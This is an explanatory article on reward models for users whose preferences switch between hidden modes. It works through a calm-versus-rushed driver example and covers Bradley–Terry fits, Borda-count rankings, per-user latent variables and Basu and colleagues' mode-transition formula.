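# Reward Models of Users Whose Preferences Switch between Hidden Modes

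## What does it mean for a user's preferences to switch between hidden modes?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to use what people say or do to learn a rule for scoring how much they like a given behaviour. A robot or recommender system can then pick the behaviour with the highest score. Most methods fit one fixed rule per person. Mode-switching reward models instead assume that the user is always in one of a few modes, each with its own scoring rule, and sometimes switches between them without saying so. The system must infer both the rules and the switches from the user's choices alone.

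Driving is the usual example. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, point out that people get impatient behind a slow car and make drastic manoeuvres they normally wouldn't, because they temporarily care more about getting ahead and less about avoiding a collision. We will use a simplified version of this example throughout, in which the driver is either calm or rushed. When stuck behind a lorry, the driver can stay there (the slow option) or pull out into a modest gap (the fast option). A calm driver prefers the slow option with probability 0.9, and a rushed driver prefers the fast one with probability 0.9.

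### Rewards, comparisons and the softmax choice rule

The technical name for the scoring rule is a reward function. It takes a trajectory, meaning a finite sequence of states and actions such as ten seconds of driving, and returns a number that is higher when the user likes the trajectory more. A raw trajectory holds far too much detail to score directly, so researchers first boil it down to a short list of numbers, its features. Basu and colleagues use five for driving: closeness to the edges of the road, speed, position relative to the lane centres, proximity to other cars, and alignment with the road. The reward is then a weighted sum,

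R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ),

where ξ is the trajectory, φ(ξ) its list of features and w a list of weights, one per feature. The system knows the features in advance. It has to learn the weights. Recent work on tailoring generative models to individual users keeps the same form: in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) the reward is again an unknown weight vector multiplied by known features.

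People cannot simply state their own weights. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that people also struggle to demonstrate what they want when the task is an aggressive driving manoeuvre or involves a robot arm with many joints, and to put a number on how good a trajectory is. Their method therefore uses pairwise comparisons, in which the user looks at two trajectories and says which one they prefer.

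Such answers are noisy, since people do not always pick the option they like more, least of all when the two are close. The standard allowance for this is the softmax choice rule: the user picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two options A and B,

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))].

The two-option case is called the Bradley–Terry model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the prevalent way to learn from pairwise comparisons. The probability of choosing an option depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. If the rewards are equal, each option has a probability of 0.5. A difference of 2.2 gives the better option a probability of 0.9, and a difference of 4.4 gives it 0.99.

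The driver's two modes can be written in these terms with just two features, progress and closeness to other cars. The slow option scores 0 on both features, and the fast option scores 1 on both. Calm weights of 1 for progress and −3.2 for closeness put the fast option 2.2 below the slow one, while rushed weights of 3.2 and −1 put it 2.2 above. (The numbers are invented to fit the example.) The driver likes progress and dislikes being close to other cars in both modes, and the switch changes only how much each counts.

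A static reward is a single reward function that the designer assumes holds for the user at all times. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, fits one by Bayesian updating. The learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability for every candidate set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that a user with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales so that the total is one. Suppose the learner allows only two possibilities, that the driver always has the calm weights or always has the rushed weights, and starts at even odds. One slow answer raises the probability of the calm weights to 0.9, a second raises it to about 0.99, and a fast answer then brings it back to 0.9. If the learner keeps only one best estimate instead of a whole distribution, the problem is ordinary logistic regression, as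 in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which treats each comparison as one observation whose inputs are the differences between the two options' features.

The order of the answers doesn't affect this calculation. "Slow, slow, fast" and "fast, slow, slow" both end at 0.9. This is because the calculation assumes, as Bıyık states explicitly, that given the weights, each answer depends only on the current question and not on earlier answers. The assumption is reasonable enough for a user with one fixed reward function, but it fails when a mood carries over from one choice to the next.

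### Markov chains, seen and unseen

The models use a Markov chain to describe how a mode carries over from one choice to the next. A Markov chain moves among a fixed set of states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A table of these probabilities, called the transition matrix, defines the chain. In the example, a calm driver becomes rushed by the next choice with probability 0.05, and a rushed driver becomes calm with probability 0.20.

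| Present mode | Next mode calm | Next mode rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Rushed | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each row adds up to one. The large entries on the diagonal mean that the user tends to stay in the current mode, which is called persistence. A calm spell lasts 1/0.05 = 20 choices on average, and a rushed spell lasts 1/0.20 = 5.

These figures settle how much of the time the driver is calm. Call the long-run share p. For the share to hold steady, departures from calm must balance arrivals:

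0.05 × p = 0.20 × (1 − p), so p = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

The driver is calm 80% of the time and rushed 20%. The average spell lengths, 20 choices for calm and 5 for rushed, give the same shares. These shares are the chain's stationary distribution, meaning that another step of the chain leaves them unchanged. The starting mode loses its influence fairly quickly. A driver who is rushed now will be calm with probability 0.20 at the next choice, 0.35 at the one after, and about 0.75 ten choices from now. The stationary distribution is therefore a sensible first guess when the system knows nothing yet about a driver, and Basu and colleagues use it that way. Some chains have more than one stationary distribution. If the modes never change, every distribution is stationary, and the designer has to choose one on other grounds.

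So far we have treated the modes as observed, but a hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states are hidden. At each step the current state randomly generates an observation, and the observer sees only the sequence of observations. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (Eskandanian and Mobasher, 2018) specifies such a model by its initial state probabilities, its transition probabilities, and its emission probabilities, which give the chance of each observation in each state. For the driver, the observations are answers to comparisons, and the emission probabilities are the 0.9 and 0.1 that the softmax choice rule gives for each mode's weights. Reward learning connects to hidden Markov models because a mode's reward function determines the emission probabilities for every possible question, including those not yet asked.

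A single answer isn't enough to be sure which mode a driver is in. Out of 100 answers, we would expect 80 to come from a calm driver and 20 from a rushed one. Of these, 8 of the calm answers and 18 of the rushed answers would be fast, so nearly a third of the fast answers would come from a calm driver. Neighbouring answers help because rushed spells tend to last. A fast answer among several others is much more likely to come from a rushed driver than an isolated one is.

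The 2019 model extends this chain by letting the chance of a switch depend on what the driver has just experienced, such as another car cutting in.

### Other reasons why answers conflict

Conflicting answers in a data set about whether slow beats fast are not enough to conclude that anyone's preferences have switched.

Conflicting answers may come from different people. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, each chatbot user has a hidden preference vector, drawn once from a common distribution, that does not change while the chatbot serves that user. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) sorts users into groups whose members share one vector. In both papers, preferences differ between users, and each user's preferences could be perfectly steady. Bıyık gives the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one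 of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the cooked-meals shelf has some room, and the toy shelf has plenty. People disagree about what the robot should do, and a single reward fitted to all of their answers is likely to make the robot fail. If the records show who gave which answer, fitting each person separately can resolve the conflict, though each fit then has fewer answers.

Or one person may have a complicated reward that never changes. Bıyık describes a car turning left across a road while a lorry hides an oncoming vehicle. The driver can avoid an accident by completing the turn briskly or by braking hard, but doing something in between causes one. A driver who ranks the brisk turn above braking, and braking above the accident, prefers more speed in one comparison and less in another. The ranking of the three options stays the same, though the preferences look inconsistent to anyone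 fitting a weighted sum with speed as a feature. The remedy is a more flexible reward function, which can be static.

Preferences that change with observable circumstances do not require hidden modes. For example, a driver may prefer the fast option only when late for an appointment. If the system knows the time and the appointment, the designer can add lateness to the features and let it interact with speed, and one static reward will then cover both late and on-time days. Hidden modes are for changes in preference that remain once the features contain everything relevant that the system can observe. A poor choice of features could therefore make a user with stable preferences look like one who switches.

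Mode-switching models are meant for a single person who ranks the same options differently at different times, for reasons the system cannot observe. Bıyık argues against sorting the data by person because a usually timid driver can drive more aggressively when in a hurry, so one person's answers may rank brisk driving above timid driving at some times and below it at others.

Even a reversal by one person on one question is weak evidence of hidden modes, because the choice rule is noisy. A permanently calm driver who answers the same question twice gives different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). When a driver switches between modes, the reversals bunch together, so the evidence for modes has to come from the order of the answers as well as their frequency.

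### Where the idea came from

Hidden Markov models of people are much older than hidden Markov models of their rewards. Basu and colleagues trace the use of these models for drivers to 2008, when Berndt, Emmert and Dietmayer used them to recognise which manoeuvre from a fixed list a driver was about to make. The hidden states could change during the drive, but they had no reward function attached. A year earlier, Kulić and Croft had used a hidden Markov model to estimate a person's emotional state around a robot, and psychiatrists have used Markov chains to describe changes of mood. Morton and Kochenderfer later modelled each driver as having a hidden style that stayed constant over a given stretch of driving.

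Researchers have also modeled changing preferences in recommender systems. A 2015 system by Hosseinzadeh Aghdam and colleagues inferred a user's changing context with a layered hidden Markov model, and Eskandanian and Mobasher tried a simpler, single-layer version on Spotify playlists. They had no record of when a real listener's taste had changed, so they created artificial changes by joining parts of two randomly chosen playlists. Their model then had to locate the join in lists that averaged about 80 items. It missed by an average of 16.3 positions with two hidden states and 17.1 with ten, compared with 21.9 for the best of the standard methods they compared and 26.1 for a random split. Recommendations that took the changes into account were also better than those from methods that ignored order.

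That is a real gain over the alternatives, but missing by 16 places in a list of 80 is not precise, and the test was easy because every list had exactly one change and never went back to an earlier taste. Two playlists picked at random from a million will also nearly always come from different people, so the result is evidence about whether a hidden Markov model can detect a change, but hardly about whether individual listeners switch. The hidden states in this work describe which items tend to follow which, and contain no reward function that could score an option the listener has never encountered.

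Meanwhile, statisticians and computer scientists were studying static mixtures, in which each answer comes from one of several reward functions drawn at random and the order of the answers doesn't matter. In robotics, preference-based reward learning of the kind Sadigh and colleagues presented in 2017 used one reward function per user. In 2019, Basu and colleagues combined these approaches in a model with several reward functions, as in a mixture, and hidden states that follow one another, as in the driver models. The model learned only from comparisons of trajectories. They stated that such a model matches human preferences more accurately than a static reward in a wide range of scenarios. Three years later, Bıyık restated the work in his thesis, writing more cautiously that such a model "may match" them more accurately.

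## What does a single static reward learn from a user who switches?

Suppose a designer puts the same question about the lorry to the driver many times, pools the answers and fits one static reward. With the driver calm for 80% of the answers and rushed for the other 20%, the overall share of slow answers is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two options' rewards equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other, ln(p/(1 − p)). The static fit therefore gives slow a higher reward than fast by ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The true difference is 2.20 for a calm driver and −2.20 for a rushed one. The fitted value matches neither and is also below their average over time, 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 2.20 = 1.32.

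A value of 1.05 describes a user who always mildly prefers to stay behind the lorry but pulls out about one time in four, with the switching treated as noise. Basu and colleagues give an example in which another car merges aggressively in front of the user's, and the user chooses to slow down. Frustrated by this, the user chooses to block the other car when a similar situation comes up in a later question. A learner that allows only one set of weights has to treat one of the two answers as a mistake.

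The static fit matches the frequency of slow answers exactly but gets their order wrong. It predicts that two consecutive answers will differ 38% of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26). For this driver they differ only 23% of the time, because the mode usually stays the same from one choice to the next.

### When would knowing the mode change anything?

A system that maximises the static reward always chooses slow, which suits the driver's present mode 80% of the time. A system with perfect knowledge of the mode would choose slow when the driver is calm and fast when the driver is rushed, and so always suit the present mode. A mode-switching model can therefore gain at most 20 percentage points here, or 2 points if the driver were rushed only 2% of the time.

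(Predicting the driver's answers is a separate task with a different ceiling. Always guessing slow is right 74% of the time, and guessing with perfect knowledge of the mode is right 90% of the time, since the answers stay noisy within each mode.)

Knowing the mode improves the system's choices only if the best option differs between modes. Suppose a rushed driver still picked slow with probability 0.6. The pooled answers would then be 84% slow, and the static system would choose slow, which would be the better option in both modes. Knowing the mode would improve the forecast of the driver's answers but would not change the system's choices.

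The present mode must also be predictable. If the driver's mode were drawn independently before every choice, with an 80% probability of calm, past answers would not help predict it. The system would choose slow every time and be right 80% of the time, the same as the static one. A little predictability may not be enough either. The two modes' preferences are equally strong in this example, so fast becomes the better choice only when the probability of a rushed driver exceeds one half. A system whose estimate of that probability moved between 10% and 40% would have learned something about the driver but would still choose slow every time. How much of the 20 points the system can gain depends on how well past answers predict the mode.

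### What the fit ranks first when there are more options

With two options, a single reward difference can reproduce any pooled choice frequency, and in the example the static system at least serves the more common mode. With three or more options, a static system may not serve even the more common mode.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's answers but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include who is answering, the day of the week and the instructions that the person was following. A hidden mode also fits this definition. They proved that a standard Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks options by Borda count, which is the average probability that the user picks an option over each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs chosen uniformly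 at random, and a reward function that can take any value for each option.

If a fit predicts too few wins for an option, raising that option's reward improves the fit. So at the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with reward, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

An option that often wins comparisons may not be worth much to the user. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a three-option example that translates directly into a user with three modes. In each mode, the user always picks the option with the higher value.

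| Option | Mode 1 (60% of the time) | Mode 2 (30%) | Mode 3 (10%) | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, and it has by far the highest average value. But B beats C 90% of the time, which gives B a higher Borda count than A. The static fit therefore ranks B first, even though A wins most direct comparisons with B.

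A system that always chose B would deliver an average value of 2.8 and give the user the best option only 30% of the time. Always choosing A would deliver 6.0, and tracking the mode perfectly would deliver 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.1. Always choosing B therefore falls 4.3 short of perfect tracking. Switching to always choosing A would recover 3.2 of that, and only the remaining 1.1 requires knowing the current mode. A comparison between a mode-switching model and a standard static fit could therefore overstate the value of tracking the mode.

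Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a small simulation. Each option was a number from 0 to 1. Up to 0.8, an option's value equalled its number. Beyond 0.8, the value was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. The average value rises across the whole range, but the Borda count drops sharply at 0.8, and the learned reward followed the Borda count.

Hidden context acts like ordinary noise when it shifts each option's value independently and by the same distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in this case, under a mild condition on the noise, a single static reward fitted to the user's choices ranks options by their average value. Switching between modes rarely works this way. Being rushed, for example, raises the value of every manoeuvre that gains time but doesn't change the value of staying put.

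In general, even a cleverer method couldn't recover the average value from the same answers. Suppose one option is always worth 0 and another is worth 3 half of the time and −1 the other half. A user who always picks the better option will pick each of them half of the time. The same holds if the second option is worth 1 half of the time and −3 the other half, yet its average value is now −1 instead of +1. If the user sometimes makes mistakes, the answers can show how strong a preference is, because people make fewer mistakes when they feel strongly. A user who followed the softmax choice rule would pick the second option 61% of the time in the first case and 39% in the second.

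A single reward can reproduce the pooled answers only if the log-odds add up across pairs. In the table they do not. A leads B by 0.41 and B leads C by 2.20, so A should lead C by 2.60, but the actual lead is 0.41. For such cases, which fall outside the theorem's ideal conditions, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit settles on the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data.

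The choice of questions can therefore change the learned ranking, even for the same user. If the designer compares all three pairs equally often, the best fit predicts that the user will pick B over A 54% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If the designer never asks about B against C, a single reward fits the remaining two pairs perfectly and ranks A first. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a similar dependence when answers carry little information. The fit then approaches a weighted least-squares compromise between the log-odds of the separate pairs, again weighted by how often each pair comes up. The cause there is limited attention rather than switching, but it can also put the wrong option first.

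*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real reward models are fitted to a sparse sample of comparisons and must use a restricted family of functions, and that both obscure the Borda ranking. The restriction matters for the weighted sums of features that Basu and colleagues use. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues about fitting one weighted sum to the pooled answers of people who each have their own weighted sum. Their construction has six options and two groups of voters. Both groups rank one option above another, but the best fit reverses the two. These two options have almost identical features, and the weights that best fit the larger disagreements elsewhere in the data put them in the wrong order. A single user with two modes would produce the same pooled data, so a static reward can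 rank one option below another even though the user prefers the first in every mode. The case is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show how often it would occur in practice.

### Putting the trigger among the features

If heavy traffic makes the driver rushed, the designer can still use a static reward by adding traffic to its features, just as with lateness for an appointment.

A separate term for traffic would add the same amount to both rewards and cancel out, so traffic has to interact with the other features. Let t be 1 in heavy traffic and 0 otherwise. The reward

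R = (1 + 2.2t) × progress + (−3.2 + 2.2t) × closeness

has the calm weights when t is 0 and the rushed weights when t is 1. It is a single function that never changes. If the driver is rushed in heavy traffic and at no other time, it captures all 20 points of the possible gain, with no hidden state to infer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a data set of chatbot conversations in which some comparisons reflect which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They expected the mixture to cause trouble for a single reward model, but most of the harmlessness comparisons had prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, so the model could recognise the type of prompt and apply the matching criterion. To study hidden context, they needed data in which the prompt didn't reveal the criterion, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite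 criterion.

Most triggers are less reliable than that. Suppose traffic is heavy 20% of the time, and the driver is rushed in 70% of heavy traffic and 7.5% of light traffic, so the driver is still rushed 20% of the time overall. Choosing fast in heavy traffic and slow otherwise suits the driver's current mode 88% of the time. Always choosing slow suits it 80% of the time, so the traffic feature recovers 8 of the 20 missing points. If the driver were rushed in only 40% of heavy traffic and 15% of light traffic, slow would be the better choice in both, and the feature would not change the system's choices.

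Adding the trigger as a feature is enough when the system can observe it and the driver responds to it in nearly the same way every time. The system can't observe some triggers, such as an argument at home or a deadline that isn't in the calendar. Responses to other triggers vary. A driver may turn aggressive or stay calm when another car cuts in, so Basu and colleagues make switching random. The system can see the car cutting in, but only the driver's later choices show how the driver reacted. A mood that outlasts its trigger is less of a problem, since the designer can add the time since the last such event as another feature.

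The defender can also include the driver's past answers among the features. A hidden-mode model predicts from the observed history, so a flexible enough function of that history could make the same prediction for the lorry question. But ten past answers to a two-way question can form 1,024 different sequences, and a designer would need a great deal of data from one driver to learn what each sequence implies. A chain with two modes and fixed switching rates needs only two switching probabilities and a set of weights for each mode, so it can learn from far fewer answers if its assumptions are roughly right. The case for a hidden state is strongest when data from each user are scarce and the cause of the switching is unobserved.

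### Reward models that allow for disagreement

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because they usually train one reward model on answers from many people. Two remedies they have tried have some features of a model with modes.

One approach is to give each option a distribution of scores instead of a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this, in which the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) of fixed width. This curve poorly describes a driver whose true difference is either 2.20 or −2.20. Siththaranjan and colleagues let the data determine the spread. In one version, each response has a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. In the other, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores,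 so it can represent a response that people either love or hate.

The spread can show that the inputs are missing something. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that the observed inputs explain, which would be 1 if hidden context had no effect. With the normal version, this share was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 for one trained on the relabelled mixture. The ten-score version showed the same pattern at lower values.

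Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. The distributional models did so in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs when responses were ranked by average score. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of each distribution, which penalises responses that people disagree about, lowered these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. With this ranking, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about 66%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

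For the driver, a method like this could flag the fast option as having a value that varies for some hidden reason, but it couldn't detect whether the driver is rushed now. Using the cautious ranking, the system would choose slow every time and stay at 80%. The method also draws the two scores in a comparison independently, so it can't represent a rush that makes all the fast options more attractive at once.

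The other remedy gives each user a latent variable, a short list of hidden numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains two networks together. An encoder takes a few comparisons that one user has answered and returns a probability distribution over that user's latent variable. The reward model uses a value drawn from this distribution to score new responses. Training favours accurate predictions of the user's other answers and penalises distributions that are far from a common prior.

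Poddar and colleagues tested the per-user reward on simulated users who each judged responses by a different criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two such users and a small language model (GPT-2), the static reward predicted 49.8% of answers correctly, the distributional reward 49.6% and the per-user reward 74.8%. With four users, the figures were 53.5%, 52.9% and 61.5%. Poddar and colleagues removed the comparisons on which all the users agreed, so the static models' scores are lower than they would be in normal use. They also note that realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale. Still, the per-user reward inferred from a few answers which reward function applied, which the distributional reward cannot do.

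That is close to what a system needs to tell calm from rushed, but the latent variable stands for a person, and the method keeps it fixed from one answer to the next. The encoder treats a user's answers as an unordered set, and training samples them at random from the user's record. A typical sample of the driver's answers would mix calm and rushed ones, so the method would produce another static fit, this time specific to the driver, with the latent variable representing someone who picks slow about 74% of the time.

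A designer could let the latent variable follow some of the user's changes by giving the encoder only the most recent answers and recomputing the variable after each choice. This might also help with preferences that drift gradually. But the designer would have to guess how many answers to include. If rushed spells last five choices on average, an estimate from the last twenty answers would usually be out of date, while an estimate from the last two could be thrown off by a single slip. The right weight for an old answer depends on how long moods last, which the method has no parameter for.

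## How does the model describe the modes and the switches between them?

In Basu and colleagues' model, how long a mode lasts depends on the user's natural tendency to switch and on what the user has just experienced. The designer supplies the natural tendency as a matrix. The system uses the user's answers to learn the effect of experience and a reward function for each mode. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) gives the fullest account of the model, and Bıyık later generalised parts of it.

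### A reward function for each mode

At any moment the user is in one of k modes. Each mode j has its own list of weights, w_j, and its reward for a trajectory ξ is the usual weighted sum of features:

R_j(ξ) = w_j · φ(ξ).

The features are the same in every mode, and the user answers comparisons by the softmax choice rule with the current mode's rewards. Earlier events matter only because they influence which mode the user is in now, so a driver who has been calm for an hour and one who calmed down a moment ago both pick the slow option with probability 0.9.

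Bıyık lets each reward be any function with adjustable parameters, not just a weighted sum, and lets the user choose among more than two options by the same rule.

A single comparison can't show a switch, so Basu and colleagues ask the user for several in a row. Each of their hierarchical queries opens with a context trajectory, which the user only watches. Then comes a chain of comparisons, called sub-queries, each starting where the user's previous choice ended. For example, a driver might watch another car cut in, choose between staying behind it and overtaking, and then face a new choice that follows from the first. The mode can change from one sub-query to the next.

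### What draws the user into a mode

In Basu and colleagues' example of switching, another car suddenly cuts in front of a calm driver. The driver thinks that someone more aggressive would have kept closer to the car ahead and left no room to cut in, and so may become aggressive.

The model represents this with a mode-utility function for each mode, which measures how strongly a trajectory draws the user into that mode. It is another weighted sum of the same features, with separate weights β_j:

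U_j(ξ) = β_j · φ(ξ).

For our driver, suppose that the mode-utility of calm has a weight of 1.5 on progress and 0 on closeness to other cars, and that the mode-utility of rushed has 0 on progress and 1.5 on closeness. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Trajectory just experienced | Progress | Closeness | Mode-utility of calm | Mode-utility of rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying behind the lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
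| Pulling out | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Another car cutting in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Open road | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

A cut-in favours the rushed mode by 1.5, an open road favours the calm mode by 1.5, and the two lorry options favour neither.

"Utility" is a slightly misleading name, because a trajectory can switch the driver into a mode in which the driver dislikes it. For example, the rushed reward weights from earlier, 3.2 for progress and −1 for closeness, give the cut-in a reward of −1. Mode-utility therefore has its own weights, separate from the reward weights. Using each mode's reward function as its mode-utility would require one fewer set of weights, but an empty road would then make drivers rushed, because the open road has a reward of 3.2 in the rushed mode and 1 in the calm one.

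The formula also leaves out a comparison that the driver in the cut-in story makes, between what happened and what would have happened to someone more aggressive. It uses only the features of what did happen. The same β would fit just as well if cut-ins simply made people angry, without any comparison. Learning β could therefore show which experiences tend to precede which modes, but it couldn't confirm that the comparison causes the switch.

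Basu and colleagues present the cut-in as a hypothetical example. Basu does report a driving-simulator study in which participants compared their own driving with a more defensive and a more aggressive style. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and the size of the difference varied significantly between driving tasks. Preferences therefore do seem to depend on the situation, but a system can usually observe the driving task, so an ordinary feature could handle that kind of dependence.

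### The probability of a switch

The designer's matrix, G, gives the user's natural switching tendencies. G_ij is the probability that a user in mode i moves to mode j when the last experience favours no mode. We use the driver's transition matrix from earlier as G, so a calm driver becomes rushed with probability 0.05 and a rushed driver stays rushed with probability 0.80.

Basu and colleagues cite psychiatric research as a precedent for describing moods with a Markov chain. In *Applications of time-series analysis to mood fluctuations in bipolar disorder* (2016), Holmes, Bonsall and colleagues had 14 patients fill in a depression questionnaire every day for four weeks before and four weeks after a treatment. They sorted the scores into three levels (zero, mild and moderate). For each patient and period, they estimated a matrix of day-to-day transition probabilities and calculated its stationary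 distribution. After treatment, 11 of the 14 patients had fewer moderate scores.

The study gives some support to a matrix like G, although four weeks provide at most 27 day-to-day transitions for estimating its nine entries. It does not support the mode-utilities. Holmes and colleagues observed the levels directly, and within each period their matrix did not depend on what the patient had been through that day.

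In Basu and colleagues' model, experience changes the probabilities in G. After trajectory ξ, a user in mode i moves to mode j with probability

P(i → j | ξ) = G_ij exp(U_j(ξ)) / Σ_m G_im exp(U_m(ξ)),

where the sum runs over all k modes, including the present one. Basu and colleagues write this as the softmax of the mode-utilities multiplied by the entry of G, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The two forms are equal, because the softmax's own denominator is the same for every destination and cancels. If all the mode-utilities are equal, the formula gives back G.

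For a calm driver who has just experienced the cut-in, the term for staying calm is 0.95 × exp(0) = 0.95, and the term for becoming rushed is 0.05 × exp(1.5) = 0.05 × 4.48 = 0.224. Dividing the rushed term by the sum of both terms gives a probability of 0.224/1.174 = 0.19 of becoming rushed. For a driver who was already rushed, the terms are 0.20 for calm and 0.80 × 4.48 = 3.585 for rushed, so the probability of staying rushed is 3.585/3.785 = 0.95.

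| Last experience | Calm driver becomes rushed | Rushed driver stays rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Cut-in | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Open road | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The driver's transition matrix therefore changes with events. If another car cut in before every choice, calm spells would last about 5 choices on average instead of 20, and rushed spells about 19 instead of 5. The driver would be rushed 78% of the time, compared with 20% when nothing provokes or soothes them.

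A cut-in multiplies the odds of being rushed next by 4.48, whatever the driver's current mode. For a calm driver, the odds rise from 1:19 to about 4.5:19, so staying calm is still much more likely. An experience would have to add more than ln 19 ≈ 2.94 to the log-odds of being rushed before a calm driver became more likely than not to switch.

Because the multiplier is the same from every mode, the model can't represent an event that pushes people in opposite directions depending on their present mode. For example, a near miss might unsettle a calm driver but make a rushed one more careful. To represent this, the model would need a separate set of mode-utility weights for each present mode.

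The option that the user picks becomes the trajectory just experienced, so an answer can both reveal the present mode and help determine the next one. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, by contrast, the observation at one step does not influence the next state. The two lorry options are neutral for our driver, but someone else might find pulling out stressful. The option that the user turned down has no effect in the model, even though the user watched it too.

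To start the chain, Basu and colleagues draw the mode during the context trajectory from the stationary distribution of G, which for the driver is 0.8 calm and 0.2 rushed. They prefer this to treating all modes as equally likely because G may make some modes rare. If the context trajectory shows a cut-in, the driver is rushed at the first comparison with probability 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.34, and picks the fast option 37% of the time, compared with 26% after a neutral context. However, the stationary distribution does not depend on experience, so it would be a poor guess for someone who had just been cut off many times.

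### What the system learns and what the designer sets

Basu and colleagues call the pair (w, β) the user's reward dynamics. The system tries to learn this pair, which contains the reward weights and mode-utility weights for every mode. The matrix G is not part of it. They call G a prior on mode transitions, but the learner never updates it.

The persistence of a mode comes from G. With our matrix, the odds of being rushed next are 4 to 1 for a driver who is rushed now and 1 to 19 for a driver who is calm, a ratio of 76. Experience multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 76. No choice of β can therefore express the difference between a driver who gets over an annoyance in a minute and one who broods on it for half an hour. The designer would have to give them different matrices, which requires knowing in advance how long each person's moods last.

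Basu and colleagues discuss three simple choices of G.

With the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the user never changes mode. The zeros cancel any effect of experience, so β does not affect the answers. Basu suggests treating all starting modes as equally likely. If the starting mode is drawn afresh for each hierarchical query, the model becomes a static mixture in which all answers within one query share a mode.

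A band matrix has non-zero entries only on and next to the diagonal, and suits modes with a natural order. Basu and colleagues' example is a driver who can be defensive, neutral or offensive, and who is more likely to go from defensive to neutral than straight to offensive. A band matrix makes the direct move impossible, however strong the provocation, whereas a small non-zero probability can rise with experience. Suppose a defensive driver naturally stays defensive with probability 0.8 and becomes neutral with probability 0.2. An experience that favours offensive by 3 over both other modes leaves those probabilities unchanged. If the designer had instead given the direct move a probability of 0.01, and lowered the probability of staying defensive to 0.79, the same experience would raise the probability of the direct move to 0.17.

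The third choice is the uniform matrix, in which every entry is 1/k. Basu and colleagues recommend it for modes that are categories with no order among them.

### How a uniform matrix removes persistence

When every entry of G is 1/k, that factor appears in every term of the transition formula and cancels:

P(i → j | ξ) = exp(U_j(ξ)) / Σ_m exp(U_m(ξ)).

The present mode i no longer appears on the right-hand side. After a cut-in, the driver is rushed with probability 4.48/5.48 = 0.82, whether the driver was calm or rushed before. Basu notes that with this matrix the probability of the answers doesn't depend on the starting mode. The same cancellation happens at every later step, so the user has no persistence at all, and only the last trajectory affects the next mode. (This last conclusion is our own derivation from the formula, not one that Basu or her colleagues draw.)

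The difference appears as soon as the provocation ends. Suppose another car cuts in on a calm driver and the next experience is neutral. Under the original G, the probability that the driver is rushed is 0.19 straight after the cut-in and still 0.19 one choice later. Without the cut-in, it would have been 0.05 and then 0.09. Under the uniform matrix, it is 0.82 straight after the cut-in and 0.50 one choice later, the same as it would have been at that point without the cut-in.

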